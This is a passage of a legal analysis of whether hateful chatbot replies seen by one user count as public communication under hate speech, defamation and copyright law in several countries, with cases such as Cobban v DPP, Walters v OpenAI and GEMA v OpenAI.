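Victoria's parliament passed its reform in April 2025, and two new criminal offences took effect on 20 September that year. *New protections against vilification*, a guide from the state's Jewish community council (JCCV), summarises them. The first prohibits conduct that would "incite" hatred, or reactions such as revulsion and serious contempt, towards people because of a protected attribute such as race or religion, and carries up to three years in prison. The second covers threats of physical harm or property damage and carries up to five years.

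The test passage urges hatred but does not threaten anyone, so the first offence is the relevant one. JCCV's description would fit words addressed to a single person, since one person can incite another. But that description is a plain-language summary, which is weak authority for applying a criminal offence to a private conversation. Commentary on the original bill may also be unreliable, because the upper house amended the bill on 2 April 2025, according to Victorian Legislation's *Justice Legislation Amendment (Anti-vilification and Social Cohesion) Bill 2024* (2024).

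If the offence applies in private, the word "incite" becomes its main limit in Variant A. The passage urges its reader to hate a group, which is normally incitement. The provider would argue that it incited nobody, because the user asked for the text and the software supplied it, much as a library supplies a book. That argument is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot, but an extremist group that had told its chatbot to win people over could not make it.

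Victoria also has civil vilification rules, which let the target of hateful conduct bring a claim without a criminal prosecution. The reformed rules apply to conduct from 15 April 2026, according to a legal handbook on AustLII. A user who belonged to the targeted group and received unrequested abuse would be a more natural claimant than the user in the test exchange.

### South Africa's Act, not yet in force

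South Africa's *Prevention and Combating of Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act, 2023* (Government Gazette, 2024) has the plainest wording of the three. It applies to a person who intentionally publishes, propagates or advocates something, or "communicates to one or more persons", so a single recipient is enough. The person must do so in a way that others could reasonably see as showing a clear intention both to cause or incite harm and to promote hatred.

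That last requirement could produce an odd result for a chatbot, because a passage that calls a minority less than human can show a clear intention to promote hatred on its face even though no person had that intention. The word "intentionally" should prevent a conviction in such a case, since the prosecutor must still identify a person who meant to communicate. But how much that person must have known about the words is open to argument.

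The Act also exempts artistic work, academic or scientific inquiry, fair and accurate reporting, and religious teaching, if carried out in good faith. The exemptions for art and religion do not cover advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement to cause harm. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a racist character's speech could point to the artistic exemption, but she did not send the text. The provider would have to argue that it had taken part in her creative work. That argument should succeed if her prompt explained the purpose, but it is harder to make if she only asked for a passage about a minority.

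President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Act in May 2024, but LawLibrary's March 2026 copy of the *Prevention and Combating of Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act, 2023* (2023) is still labelled "uncommenced". The justice department published draft regulations in November 2025 and invited comments until 28 January 2026. MambaOnline's *Progress at Last?*, a report on an LGBTQ news site, explains that the authorities cannot fully enforce the Act without the regulations. Prosecutors cannot charge anyone under the Act until it commences, but they can use older offences, as they did against Adam Catzavelos over a racist video he sent to a WhatsApp group.

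### Where sending is enough

An older British offence, section 127(1) of the Communications Act 2003, does not even require a second person. It punishes anyone who sends a grossly offensive message over a public electronic communications network, or causes one to be sent. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the message stirred up hatred or was likely to. The maximum sentence is six months, compared with seven years for the Scottish offence.

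The leading case is *DPP v Collins* (2006), in which a man left racist telephone messages for his MP's office. The House of Lords held that the sender commits the offence by sending the message, whether or not anyone takes offence. Saunders Law's *How can a private WhatsApp chat cause public offence* notes that nobody has to have seen the message. A court judges the words by the basic standards of society. The sender must also intend to insult the people the message concerns or be aware that they may find it grossly offensive.

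In 2024 the High Court applied *Collins* to a private chat. Jonathan Cobban and Joel Borders were two of seven Metropolitan Police officers in a WhatsApp group that also included Wayne Couzens, who later murdered Sarah Everard. Between April and August 2019 Cobban and Borders sent racist, misogynistic and homophobic messages, and nobody in the group objected. Investigators found the messages on Couzens's phone after his arrest in the Everard case. A magistrates' court sentenced Cobban and Borders to 12 weeks in prison for each offence.

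The officers argued that section 127 did not cover private messages between people who were happy to receive them. *Cobban and Borders v DPP* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2024) records that the officers never intended the messages to go further and did not expect members of the groups they mocked to read them. Both sides accepted that WhatsApp messages travel over a public network. The court regarded *Collins* as binding and dismissed the appeals, according to *Cobban and another v Director of Public Prosecutions* (New Law Journal, 2024).

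The High Court nevertheless thought the point important enough for the Supreme Court to consider. In January 2025 the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal because the application did not raise "an arguable point of law" (*Cobban and another (Appellants) v Director of Public Prosecutions (Respondent)*, UK Supreme Court, 2024). In April 2026 another court relied on *Cobban* when it reheard a man's case under section 127(1) (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026).

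In the Frankfurt case, German judges refused to put police officers on trial for comparable messages because sharing them in closed chats was not distribution, while English judges upheld prison sentences because the officers had used the internet to send them. The English offence applies whether or not a message is public, so the judges did not have to decide whether the chat was public.

Variant A could satisfy much of section 127. The reply travels over the internet, the passage is surely grossly offensive, and the user's willingness to read it is no defence. But Cobban and Borders chose their own words, whereas an ordinary provider's staff have not seen the reply. A prosecutor would therefore have much the same difficulty proving intention or awareness as under section 18 of the Public Order Act.

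### Variant A without an audience requirement

In Scotland, the provider's first argument in Variant A would be that the chatbot is only the user's writing tool, so nobody communicated the passage to another person. Under most of the laws in earlier sections, a provider that lost this argument could still say that one reader is not a public. That second argument is not available under section 4, so who counts as the speaker matters more in Scotland than almost anywhere else.

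For most protected groups, the offence also requires an intention to stir up hatred, and this should be decisive. If the passage attacks Muslims as a religious group, an ordinary provider that tried to prevent such replies lacks that intention and commits no offence. An extremist group that built its chatbot to spread hatred of Muslims could commit the offence with its first reply, and the number of users would affect its sentence more than whether it was convicted.

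For racial hatred, the prosecutor can instead rely on the likelihood that hatred would be stirred up. The effect on the particular reader then matters, as it does in England. The same passage might influence a lonely teenager but not a committed racist or a novelist, so its wording alone cannot prove the offence.

The wider audience can also matter under the likelihood test, because section 4 does not require the recipient to be the person who comes to hate the group. If the user's prompt mentions a leaflet for Saturday's march, a reasonable person might think the reply will stir up hatred among those who receive the leaflet. Evidence of planned publicity would therefore make a prosecutor's case much stronger, even though a prosecutor in Scotland does not have to prove publicity.

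An unaware provider has less specific protection in Scotland than in England, where section 18 has its own awareness requirement. Tomkins asked Yousaf why the Scottish bill had no equivalent, and Yousaf suggested that the general defence of reasonable behaviour might cover lack of awareness. Parliament kept that defence and did not add a separate one.

The reasonableness defence may still help a careful provider. The provider only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, for example about its safeguards and how rarely they fail. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the communication was not reasonable. A provider that had ignored a year of complaints about similar replies would have a much weaker defence.

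Rights to expression and privacy also limit liability, though less reliably. The Scottish Act requires courts deciding what is reasonable to have particular regard to freedom of expression, including the freedom to offend, shock or disturb. Article 10 of the European Convention protects receiving information as well as imparting it, so convicting the provider would also restrict what the user may read. Article 8 protects the user's correspondence. But the officers in *Cobban* relied on both articles and lost, even though every recipient had accepted the messages. A civilian at home has a better claim to privacy than police officers discussing the public they serve, and a seven-year maximum sentence needs a stronger justification than a six-month one.

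Together, these limits probably protect an ordinary provider in Variant A, but less predictably than a publicity element would. A company can know in advance that only one person will see a reply, but not how that person will react or whether a court will consider its safeguards reasonable.

### Asking for a reply and sending one

The user faces much less legal risk than the provider. She sends a request to software, and only she receives the hateful text. The Scottish and South African offences require her to communicate with another person, and she has not done so. It would also be hard to argue that she incited anyone, unless the law treats inciting oneself as incitement.

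The history of the Act is a good answer to a prosecutor who argues that she is an accomplice because she encouraged the provider to commit its offence. Scots law does punish people who incite or procure a crime, and on a literal reading she asked a company to send her abusive material. But the original bill contained an offence of possessing inflammatory material, which the committee removed. If a person in Scotland may lawfully keep a racist pamphlet to read alone, it would be strange to convict her for asking for one.

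Asking a chatbot for a hateful passage also reveals less about a person than sending one to a friend. The sender has chosen the words and the reader, and usually wants the friend to agree, laugh or pass it on. Someone who asks for a passage hasn't yet seen the words, and may share the hatred or may be a teacher, a novelist or a content moderator.

Section 127 makes the distinction less secure, because it also covers causing a grossly offensive message to be sent. The user's prompt causes the reply, and under *Collins* she could not object that she was its only reader. If she explicitly asked for racist abuse, she could hardly deny knowing that the reply might be grossly offensive. A court could avoid convicting her by holding that a person does not cause a message to be sent merely by requesting information for herself, or that a conviction would interfere disproportionately with her rights.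 Her prompt is also a message, so if it is full of racial abuse, she has sent that abuse over a public network herself, and it may not matter that only a machine received it.

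## Defamation and copyright: when one reader is enough

Defamation law, which protects people's reputations, treats a false accusation as published once one person other than its target has read or heard it. Scotland's hate speech offence similarly requires only "another person". Copyright law does require a public for some purposes, but it can treat people who receive the same work separately as a single public. Judges have already dealt with chatbot cases in both fields, and a prosecutor arguing that a private reply is public would probably cite them. These cases offer almost no help with Variant A. Copyright is more useful in Variant B, mainly where a chatbot repeats an existing text.

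### Publication to one person

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an unofficial but influential summary of American case law, defines publication as communicating defamatory matter, intentionally or by a negligent act, to someone other than the person defamed. A personal letter, a telephone call or a note on a former employee's job record is enough. But a man who accuses a woman of theft when nobody else is present has not published anything, because the accusation cannot lower anyone else's opinion of her.

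This rule makes sense because a reputation is what other people think of someone, and one person's opinion can matter a great deal. An employer who reads a false claim that a job applicant stole from her last firm may reject her, even if nobody else ever sees the claim.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, applies the rule to chatbots in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He writes that "publication" is a technical term in libel law and has always covered statements made to one person. In his view, a chatbot's false answer about a named person therefore meets the requirement as soon as one user reads it. He was responding to the argument that a chatbot's answers are not really published, because each goes to one user and the wording may differ from user to user.

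Volokh contrasts libel with legal rules that do require a wide audience. In American law, people can sue over the disclosure of private facts, or over a portrayal in a false light, only if the defendant gave the statement "publicity". That means communicating it to the public at large, or to so many people that it is substantially certain to become public knowledge. Most of the hate speech offences in earlier sections are closer to these rules than to libel. Volokh thinks a chatbot could meet the publicity requirement by giving many people roughly the same statement at different times. He compares it to a website, which also reaches its readers one at a time.

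Volokh's reading of the libel rule is convincing, because the definition does not depend on how many people receive a statement or whether software delivers it. His website comparison is weaker. Everyone who opens a web page can see the same existing text, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Volokh allows for some variation but does not say how much, which is the main difficulty in Variant B. He was also writing about civil claims, not offences that can lead to prison.

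### The journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia considered a false accusation that ChatGPT had shown to one person. Inforrm, a media law blog, recounts that the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a real lawsuit about firearms and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented summary that linked Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights commentator, to embezzlement. Riehl knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings about inaccuracy, and concluded that the accusation was false before acting on it.

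Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 the court granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, for three independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output as stating actual facts about Walters, so it had no defamatory meaning.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He could not prove negligence, or the "actual malice" that public figures have to prove, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.
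- He had no damages that he could recover.

None of these is a finding that one reader was too few. If the court had thought so, it could have rejected the claim on that ground alone, but its silence is not a ruling that OpenAI had published the accusation. Inforrm treats as open the questions of who, if anyone, publishes an AI-generated statement and how to measure the extent of publication when each user may see something different. *Walters* is therefore consistent with Volokh's argument but is not authority for it.

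The outcome depended heavily on who the one reader was, because a single reader can cause all the harm that defamation law exists to remedy or no harm at all. If an employer had asked ChatGPT about Walters, believed the answer and cancelled a contract with him, Walters would have had a much better case on meaning and damages, though not necessarily on fault.

The argument about meaning would help a provider accused of hate speech less than one accused of defamation. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes may stop a reader from treating an invented crime as fact. But the passage in the test exchange calls a group less than human and urges the reader to hate them. That appeal does not depend entirely on whether she believes any particular claim, so a warning about accuracy would be a poor answer to it.

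English libel law also requires that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation (Defamation Act 2013, section 1). Inforrm doubts that a claimant could show this if the only reader disbelieved the statement. The size of the audience therefore matters in English libel too, but as evidence of harm. Section 19 of the Public Order Act makes the audience part of the offence, so a prosecutor cannot make up for the lack of a public audience by proving that the one reader was especially impressionable.

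### Why the libel rule does not carry over

A prosecutor in England could hardly rely on libel law, where a letter with one reader counts as published, to interpret the word "publishes" in section 19. The Act limits publication to the public or a section of the public, and that limit would have no effect if one reader were always enough. The Court of Appeal also rejected a comparison with libel in *Sheppard and Whittle*, where the defendants relied on it.

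Even in defamation law, the one-reader rule is not universal. French law, for example, exempts confidential letters about an absent person. The common law's broad idea of publication is a choice about how to protect reputations, so it is weak evidence of what "public" means in a criminal statute.

Defamation law and hate speech law also treat carelessness and victims differently. Under the *Restatement*, a person who negligently leaves a defamatory note where others can see it may have published it, but under *Keegstra*, negligence does not make a conversation criminal if the speaker intended it to be private. Defamation law does not cover a statement that only its target hears, whereas Germany's section 192a protects the recipient of hate mail.

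The best argument for applying the libel rule to hate speech is that a single reader can do the harm that hate speech laws are meant to prevent. That is a fair reason to pass a law like Scotland's, but it does not justify a court ignoring the word "public" in a law that contains it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that existing general-purpose law, which judges develop case by case, can usually deal with new technology without new statutes. Volokh's argument fits that view well, because the libel definition covers a chatbot's answer without any change. The publicity element fits less easily, because a judge who treated one chatbot user as "the public" would be changing the old rule and would have to explain why a letter to one friend was still private.

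### How copyright counts separate audiences

EU copyright law gives authors the right to control communication of their works to the public, including making a work available for people to open whenever they like. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), a formal recommendation to the EU Court of Justice, quotes the equivalent rule for certain other right holders. Under that rule, members of the public must be able to access the material "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them".

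A film streaming service, for example, makes a film available to the public even if only one subscriber chooses it on a given evening and watches it alone at home, because all its subscribers could have chosen it. American copyright law has a similar rule for public performances. As Volokh notes, it covers transmissions to members of the public who receive them in separate places and at different times.

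Copyright law therefore always treats a single viewer as one member of a larger audience. This resembles *Sheppard*, where the police officer mattered as a reader only because other people could have opened the same pages.

Counting people together in this way suits a law that protects a market. If a thousand people each get a song's lyrics for free, the songwriter may lose a thousand small payments, whether those people read the lyrics together or separately.

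### The song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court applied copyright rules to ChatGPT. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, had sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine German songs. One was "Atemlos", according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). GEMA claimed that the chatbot had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

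CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court distinguished two kinds of copying: memorisation of the lyrics in the language model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reproduction of the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. According to CMS, OpenAI denied that its models stored particular training texts. It said they had learned statistical patterns from large datasets and generated each answer in response to a prompt, so the user was responsible for any infringement.

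The judges disagreed, holding that memorising the lyrics was already reproduction and that the answers reproduced them again if they contained essential and original elements of the text (Osborne Clarke, 2025). They also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public by providing those answers to users. That conclusion fits the usual rule about individually chosen places and times, since anyone with access to ChatGPT could ask for the words of the same song, much as a subscriber chooses a film.

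The court also rejected the attempt to blame users. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports the court's view that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the person who types them. A user who asks for a song's lyrics contributes little more than its title. OpenAI had trained and operated the models, which determined what the answers contained.

This part of the judgment could help a hate speech prosecutor even in Variant A, because the user in the test exchange also types a fairly simple request and the chatbot supplies nearly all the words. If a court follows the Munich approach, the provider will struggle to argue that its chatbot is just the user's writing tool. But that settles only who is communicating, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that the communication was public and that the provider had the required mental element.

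GEMA won an injunction, damages and an order for information, but lost a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people. According to Conventus Law, the court acknowledged that compliance might be technically difficult because a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but it still required the provider to prevent further infringements.

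The judgment has limited authority. It concerns nine song lyrics, comes from a court of first instance and was not yet final when the European Audiovisual Observatory reported on it. OpenAI announced plans to appeal. The Munich judges referred no questions to the EU Court of Justice, but they mentioned a Hungarian case about the same rules that was already pending there.

### The singer, the dolphins and the press publisher

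That case is *Like Company v Google*, which the Court of Justice calls its first on generative AI. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that in July 2023 that site published an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article.

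Gemini's answer described a special pool measuring 25 metres by 15 metres, and critics who feared the dolphins would not adapt. Neither appeared in the article. Like Company claims that Google nevertheless infringed its rights repeatedly between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers, not on copyright in the articles, but that right uses the same concept of making available to the public.

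A Hungarian court referred the case in April 2025, and the Court of Justice heard it on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether a chatbot communicates to the public when its answer partly matches a publisher's text, and whether it matters that the chatbot composes answers by predicting the next word. The Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, but they follow most such opinions. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expected the judgment in the following months.

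The Munich case depended on memorisation, whereas this one concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which Gemini can search for a web page while preparing its answer and use what it finds. The Advocate General advises the court to treat the resulting answer as a copy only if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs the original. A paraphrase can meet that test, but an answer that only repeats the facts cannot, because the publisher does not own them.

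He requires more than one such answer for making available to the public. The article's expression must be systematically recognisable in answers to related queries, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), a law firm's summary. This is the closest any of these authorities comes to the difference between Variants A and B. Each answer still goes to one user, but a consistent pattern of answers can amount to giving the public access.

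According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, the Advocate General would hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is built into its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to prevent that use credibly and effectively. Occasional accidents are not decisive. He concludes that the dolphin summary probably does not infringe the publisher's right, because it does not seem to retain the article's recognisable expression and Google appears to have adequate safeguards. The Hungarian court will make the final assessment of the facts.

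### Existing texts and newly written ones

The Munich ruling is a poor precedent for text that a chatbot composes anew for each user. The lyrics existed before anyone typed a prompt, and users who asked for the same song could receive largely the same words. The public therefore had access to an identifiable text, which is not true of newly composed replies.

A single chatbot can produce both kinds of text. Hong reports that at the hearing in *Like Company*, Google's lawyer said that its model "constructs text probabilistically" but acknowledged that repetition of memorised passages cannot be completely ruled out in such systems. A court would therefore have to examine the particular replies rather than rely on a general description of how chatbots work.

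Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a chapter of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery from the early twentieth century, and the chatbot recites it word for word. Others could get the same chapter by asking for it, so the Munich reasoning fits well. Section 130(2) of the German Criminal Code also punishes making hateful content "available to the public", which is nearly the same wording as in copyright law. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the provider had made the chapter available to everyone, even if only one user had asked for it so far.

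The same argument could apply to a chatbot that finds a neo-Nazi manifesto online and reproduces it for anyone who asks. In either case, the provider could still dispute intent, or rely on the German exemptions for teaching and research if the service presented the text for those purposes.

The Advocate General's approach looks more promising for newly written text, because he accepts that a paraphrase can infringe and that separate answers can form a pattern. But he looks for the recognisable expression of one earlier work. A thousand replies that blame the same minority for high rents, each in its own words, share only an idea, which copyright law lets anyone repeat, so they would not count as the same work.

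Hate speech law has a better reason than copyright law to group replies by their message, since a racist conspiracy theory does similar harm in any wording. The Canadian tribunal took roughly that approach to the recorded hate messages on Taylor's phone line. But a prosecutor who groups replies this way can no longer rely on copyright cases to show that they are the same material.

### Civil claims and criminal offences

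The difference in purpose also matters, though it does not always help the provider. Lost payments add up fairly predictably with each reader, whereas a thousand people who each read a hateful passage alone may never disturb the public peace. Copyright is therefore a weak guide to Germany's section 130 and to the English offences, which Parliament based on public order. Counting separate readers is more reasonable if an offence is meant to stop hatred from spreading at all, because the passage may persuade each of them.

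The consequences differ too. GEMA wanted OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay, and the Munich court could order all three. Criminal cases can end in prison, so courts have to be more careful with an ambiguous word, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was with "disseminate" in the pub landlord's case.

The Advocate General's test for responsibility also requires less fault than most hate speech offences do. A provider could be held responsible just for having inadequate safeguards, which is closer to negligence than to intention. Of the offences in earlier sections, Norway's is the most similar because it requires only gross negligence.

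If a provider has built the hateful replies into its service, as an extremist group would, his test and the criminal law could lead to the same result. Even then, the group's instructions to the chatbot would help a prosecutor more than any copyright case would.

An ordinary provider could even use the copyright cases to defend itself. Under the Advocate General's approach, an isolated copy of a news article in one user's chat does not make the article available to the public, and a provider with credible safeguards is not responsible for occasional accidents. If those arguments can defeat a civil copyright claim, a criminal court would need a good reason to treat a single hateful reply in Variant A more severely.

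## When a private reply is forwarded, posted or leaked

The user may forward a private reply to a friend (Variant C) or post it on an open page (Variant D), or it may be leaked against her wishes. Passing the text on is her own act of communication, regardless of what wrote it, so a court would have to consider the publicity element again, this time for her conduct.

A user's decision to share a private chatbot reply seldom makes the provider's original reply to her public as well. The provider faces greater legal risk if someone who works there knew what she planned, or if its own website displayed the conversation publicly.

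### Forwarding the reply to one friend

In Variant C, the user has read the passage and chosen to send it to one friend. Under most of the laws in earlier sections, one recipient is too few. One friend is not a section of the public in England, and a message between friends is a private conversation in Canada. In Germany, she does not disseminate the passage unless she expects the friend to spread it further. Swiss law protects her better than it protects the provider, because friendship is the sort of personal tie that makes a remark private.

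In Scotland, however, forwarding the passage can be an offence. In Variant A she could say that she had communicated only with software, but in Variant C the recipient is plainly "another person". The prosecutor would still have to prove that she intended to stir up hatred or, for racial hatred, that forwarding the passage was likely to do so. What she wrote above the passage would probably be the best evidence, because "Look what this thing came up with" suggests a very different purpose from "every word of this is true".

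In England, she could still be charged with sending a grossly offensive message, and after *Cobban* the friend's willingness to receive it would be no defence. In France, a court might fine her for non-public incitement.

If the friend then posts the passage, he is its publisher. The user shares responsibility only if she encouraged him to post it or expected, to the degree the law requires, that he would.

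### Posting it for everyone

In Variant D, anyone can open the page containing the passage, which satisfies the publicity element in every country discussed so far that has one. In Austria and Norway, where the number of people matters, courts count those who could have seen the post, even if few did.

An English court can jail someone for posts that few people saw. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Court Jails Man for Racist Tweets Seen Only 33 Times*, Luke Yarwood received 18 months in prison for posts he wrote after the attack on the Magdeburg Christmas market in December 2024. The court considered that the posts' low reach did not reduce the risk, since they explicitly called for violence. But Yarwood had pleaded guilty to publishing material intended to stir up racial hatred, so the court did not have to decide whether 33 views amounted to a section of the public. Under the reasoning in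 *Sheppard*, the deciding fact is that people in general could open the posts.

Prosecutors in England usually charge racist posts under section 19. Joseph Haythorne, for example, received a 15-month sentence under it for online material connected with the disorder in Rotherham (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *R v Haythorne*, sentencing remarks, 2025). Section 19 does not require the accused to have written the material, so a user who posts a chatbot's passage gains little by pointing out that a machine wrote it.

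People who share other people's propaganda are in a similar position. Lee Cole admitted six offences under sections 19 and 21 after posting racist messages on several sites. He had also shared a video by National Action, a banned far-right group, UK Defence Journal reports. He received a 12-month prison sentence, suspended for two years. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Gateshead Man Sentenced for Inciting Racial Hatred* describes him as having committed the offences "through recklessness", which presumably refers to the version of the offence that requires only a likelihood of stirring up hatred. Similarly, under English libel law, someone who repeats a false accusation cannot escape liability by naming the person who made it first.

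The user is also easier to convict than the provider because she asked for the passage, read it and decided who should see it next. She could hardly rely on section 19's defence for people who were unaware of the content.

There are exceptions. A user may ask for a post in a language she can't read and publish it without knowing that the chatbot has added abuse. Another may post a screenshot of a reply, such as Grok's about Auschwitz, to complain about it. She knows what the reply contains, but she does not intend to stir up hatred, and her criticism makes the post less likely to do so. Cropping out the worst sentences would still be safer, because other people can copy the picture without her comment.

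### Prosecutions involving AI-generated material

It is hard to find a reported conviction that clearly rests on AI-generated hate material. Two cases come close, though neither settles much.

Wayne O'Rourke received three years in prison in England for inciting racism on X. One of his posts, about the killing of three girls in Southport in 2024, had almost 700,000 impressions. *Three year prison sentence for X user who incited racism online*, by Tell MAMA, a group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, reports that he had also posted AI-generated images linking Muslim men to bestiality. It is unclear whether these images formed part of the charges. He had posted much other racist material, so the prosecution may not have needed them.

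The other case comes from the United States, where hate speech is not in itself a crime. Dazhon Darien, a school's former athletic director, received four months in jail for disrupting the school's operations with a fake recording of the principal, Eric Eiswert, disparaging Black students and Jewish people. Experts concluded that the recording was AI-generated. According to Value the Markets' *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail*, it spread through the school community and widely on social media. Not long before, Eiswert had told Darien that the school would not renew his contract.

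In Darien's case, AI mattered because it made people believe that the principal had said these things. The passage in the test exchange doesn't impersonate anyone. If the user posts it under her own name, readers will take it as her opinion, and a prosecutor would have little reason to mention the chatbot except to use her prompt as evidence of what she wanted.

### Adam Catzavelos's video

A South African man faced legal proceedings over a video that spread beyond the friends he reportedly sent it to. In 2018 Adam Catzavelos, a Johannesburg businessman, filmed himself on a Greek beach celebrating the absence of Black people, whom he called by a racial slur. According to Panafrican News Agency's *South African fined for racial abuse video*, he sent the clip to a few friends over WhatsApp, they reposted it, and it went viral within hours. A radio report reproduced by the South African Human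 Rights Commission (SAHRC, 2019) says instead that he "posted" the video. The difference matters to whether his communication was public, but neither set of proceedings seems to have depended on it.

The commission took him to the equality court, which hears civil claims about discrimination and hate speech. The Citizen reports that he agreed the video had been disseminated and was hate speech, but disputed the damages. The commission at first insisted on at least R200,000. In August 2019 they settled for R150,000, payable to a charitable foundation in Soweto, along with 160 hours of community service and a public apology. The magistrate made the agreement a court order, according to HeraldLIVE's *SAHRC welcomes Catzavelos fine, says his actions show remorse* (2019).

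The criminal case followed a complaint by the Economic Freedom Fighters, a political party. The charge was *crimen injuria*, the South African offence of seriously and intentionally violating another person's dignity. Prosecutors said the settlement did not affect this charge, because a criminal court applies a different test and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt (SAHRC reproduces their statement). Catzavelos had questioned whether a South African court could try him for something he did in Greece, but he pleaded guilty in December 2019. He was sentenced to a R50,000 fine or two years in prison, wholly suspended for five years on condition that he did not commit a similar offence, according to SAHRC's *Catzavelos* (2020).

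The courts therefore held Catzavelos responsible for what he had said and sent. The friends who reposted the clip do not appear to have faced a case, although the people he insulted would probably never have heard of it without them. But the proceedings are weak authority for holding a sender responsible for a leak. South Africa's equality legislation covers communicating hate speech as well as publishing it, and *crimen injuria* does not require a public audience, so nobody had to prove that he was legally responsible for his friends' decision to repost. He conceded that the video had been disseminated, but he did so as part of a dispute he was trying to settle, and no court tested the concession.

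A chatbot user who forwards a passage to friends takes much the same risk as Catzavelos did. The provider's position is less similar, because Catzavelos chose the words himself and knew what he was sending.

### Whether posting makes the original reply public

Suppose the chatbot writes the passage on Monday and the user posts it on Friday. If the reply was private on Monday, the post should not ordinarily turn the provider into a publisher, because a court judges an offence by what the accused did and had in mind at the time. Otherwise the provider's guilt would depend on whether the user later chose to post the reply.

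The point is not quite settled everywhere. Under the older Swiss case about the seven posted books, a prosecutor could argue that the reply in Variant D becomes public once the user passes it on. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the provider meant the passage to spread, or at least accepted that it would.

The prosecution should therefore fail if the provider neither intended nor expected the user to post the passage. In Canada, such a provider has not wilfully promoted hatred to anyone outside the conversation, and *Keegstra* protects a speaker whose private words become public by accident. In Germany, too, the abstract possibility that a reader will pass something on isn't enough.

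The user's decision to share a reply is also a reason not to treat the provider as having caused its publication. English criminal law generally does not treat one person as causing what another adult freely and knowingly decides to do. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man supplied a syringe of heroin to someone who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the drug to be administered. A user who copies a passage and posts it likewise makes her own informed decision.

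A provider that foresaw the post is harder to defend. Every large chatbot company knows that some users publish what the chatbot writes, but only in the general way that a printer manufacturer knows some customers print racist leaflets. A request for "a post for my public page" is far more specific evidence that the user will publish the reply. If the company's software flags such a request, and an employee reads it and the reply but lets the user keep getting more, someone at the company knows about both the content and the plan to publish it.

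In England, the prosecutor would then probably treat the user as the main offender and the provider as her accomplice. The user's free choice to commit the crime doesn't prevent this, because an accomplice always helps someone else who has decided to commit it. The prosecutor would have to prove that the provider's employee intended to assist the user. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foresight of the crime is evidence of that intention but is not the same thing. Alternatively, the prosecutor could use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which covers someone who gives help believing that an offence will be committed. Believing that some user might one day post something hateful falls well short of this.

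In Germany, conditional intent would be enough. But in either country, a human would hardly ever see a request for a social media post before the user got her answer.

The provider may also have supplied a button for sharing replies. If the button only copies text to the clipboard, it adds almost nothing to what the user could already do. If it publishes the reply directly to her social media account, it helps her more, but she still chooses to press it, and the prosecutor would have to prove the same intention or belief as before. He could use the button as evidence that the company expected publication, but not sensibly as evidence that it expected hatred, since most people share recipes, jokes and work.

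If the provider hosts the shared conversation on its own website, it is no longer just the author of a reply that someone else has published, because strangers are reading the passage on its pages. It would probably argue that it is only storing what a user asked it to store. That argument is somewhat better here than in Variant A, where the Scottish exception for information "provided by a recipient of the service" fitted badly. By pressing the button, the user has at least selected the text and asked for it to go online, even though the chatbot wrote most of it.

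### Shared conversations in search engines

In the summer of 2025, users of two chatbots discovered how easily a shared conversation can reach strangers. Both services let users create links to conversations to send to friends or colleagues, but made the links searchable in different ways.

After creating a link to a chat, ChatGPT users could tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A note explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. Fast Company counted almost 4,500 conversations in Google results, some of them about mental health and relationships, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher later collected nearly 100,000.

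OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident (Fortune, 2025). On 26 April, OpenAI had told users on its help page that shared links were "not designed to show up in public search results", but two days later it changed the page to say that users could choose to have them indexed.

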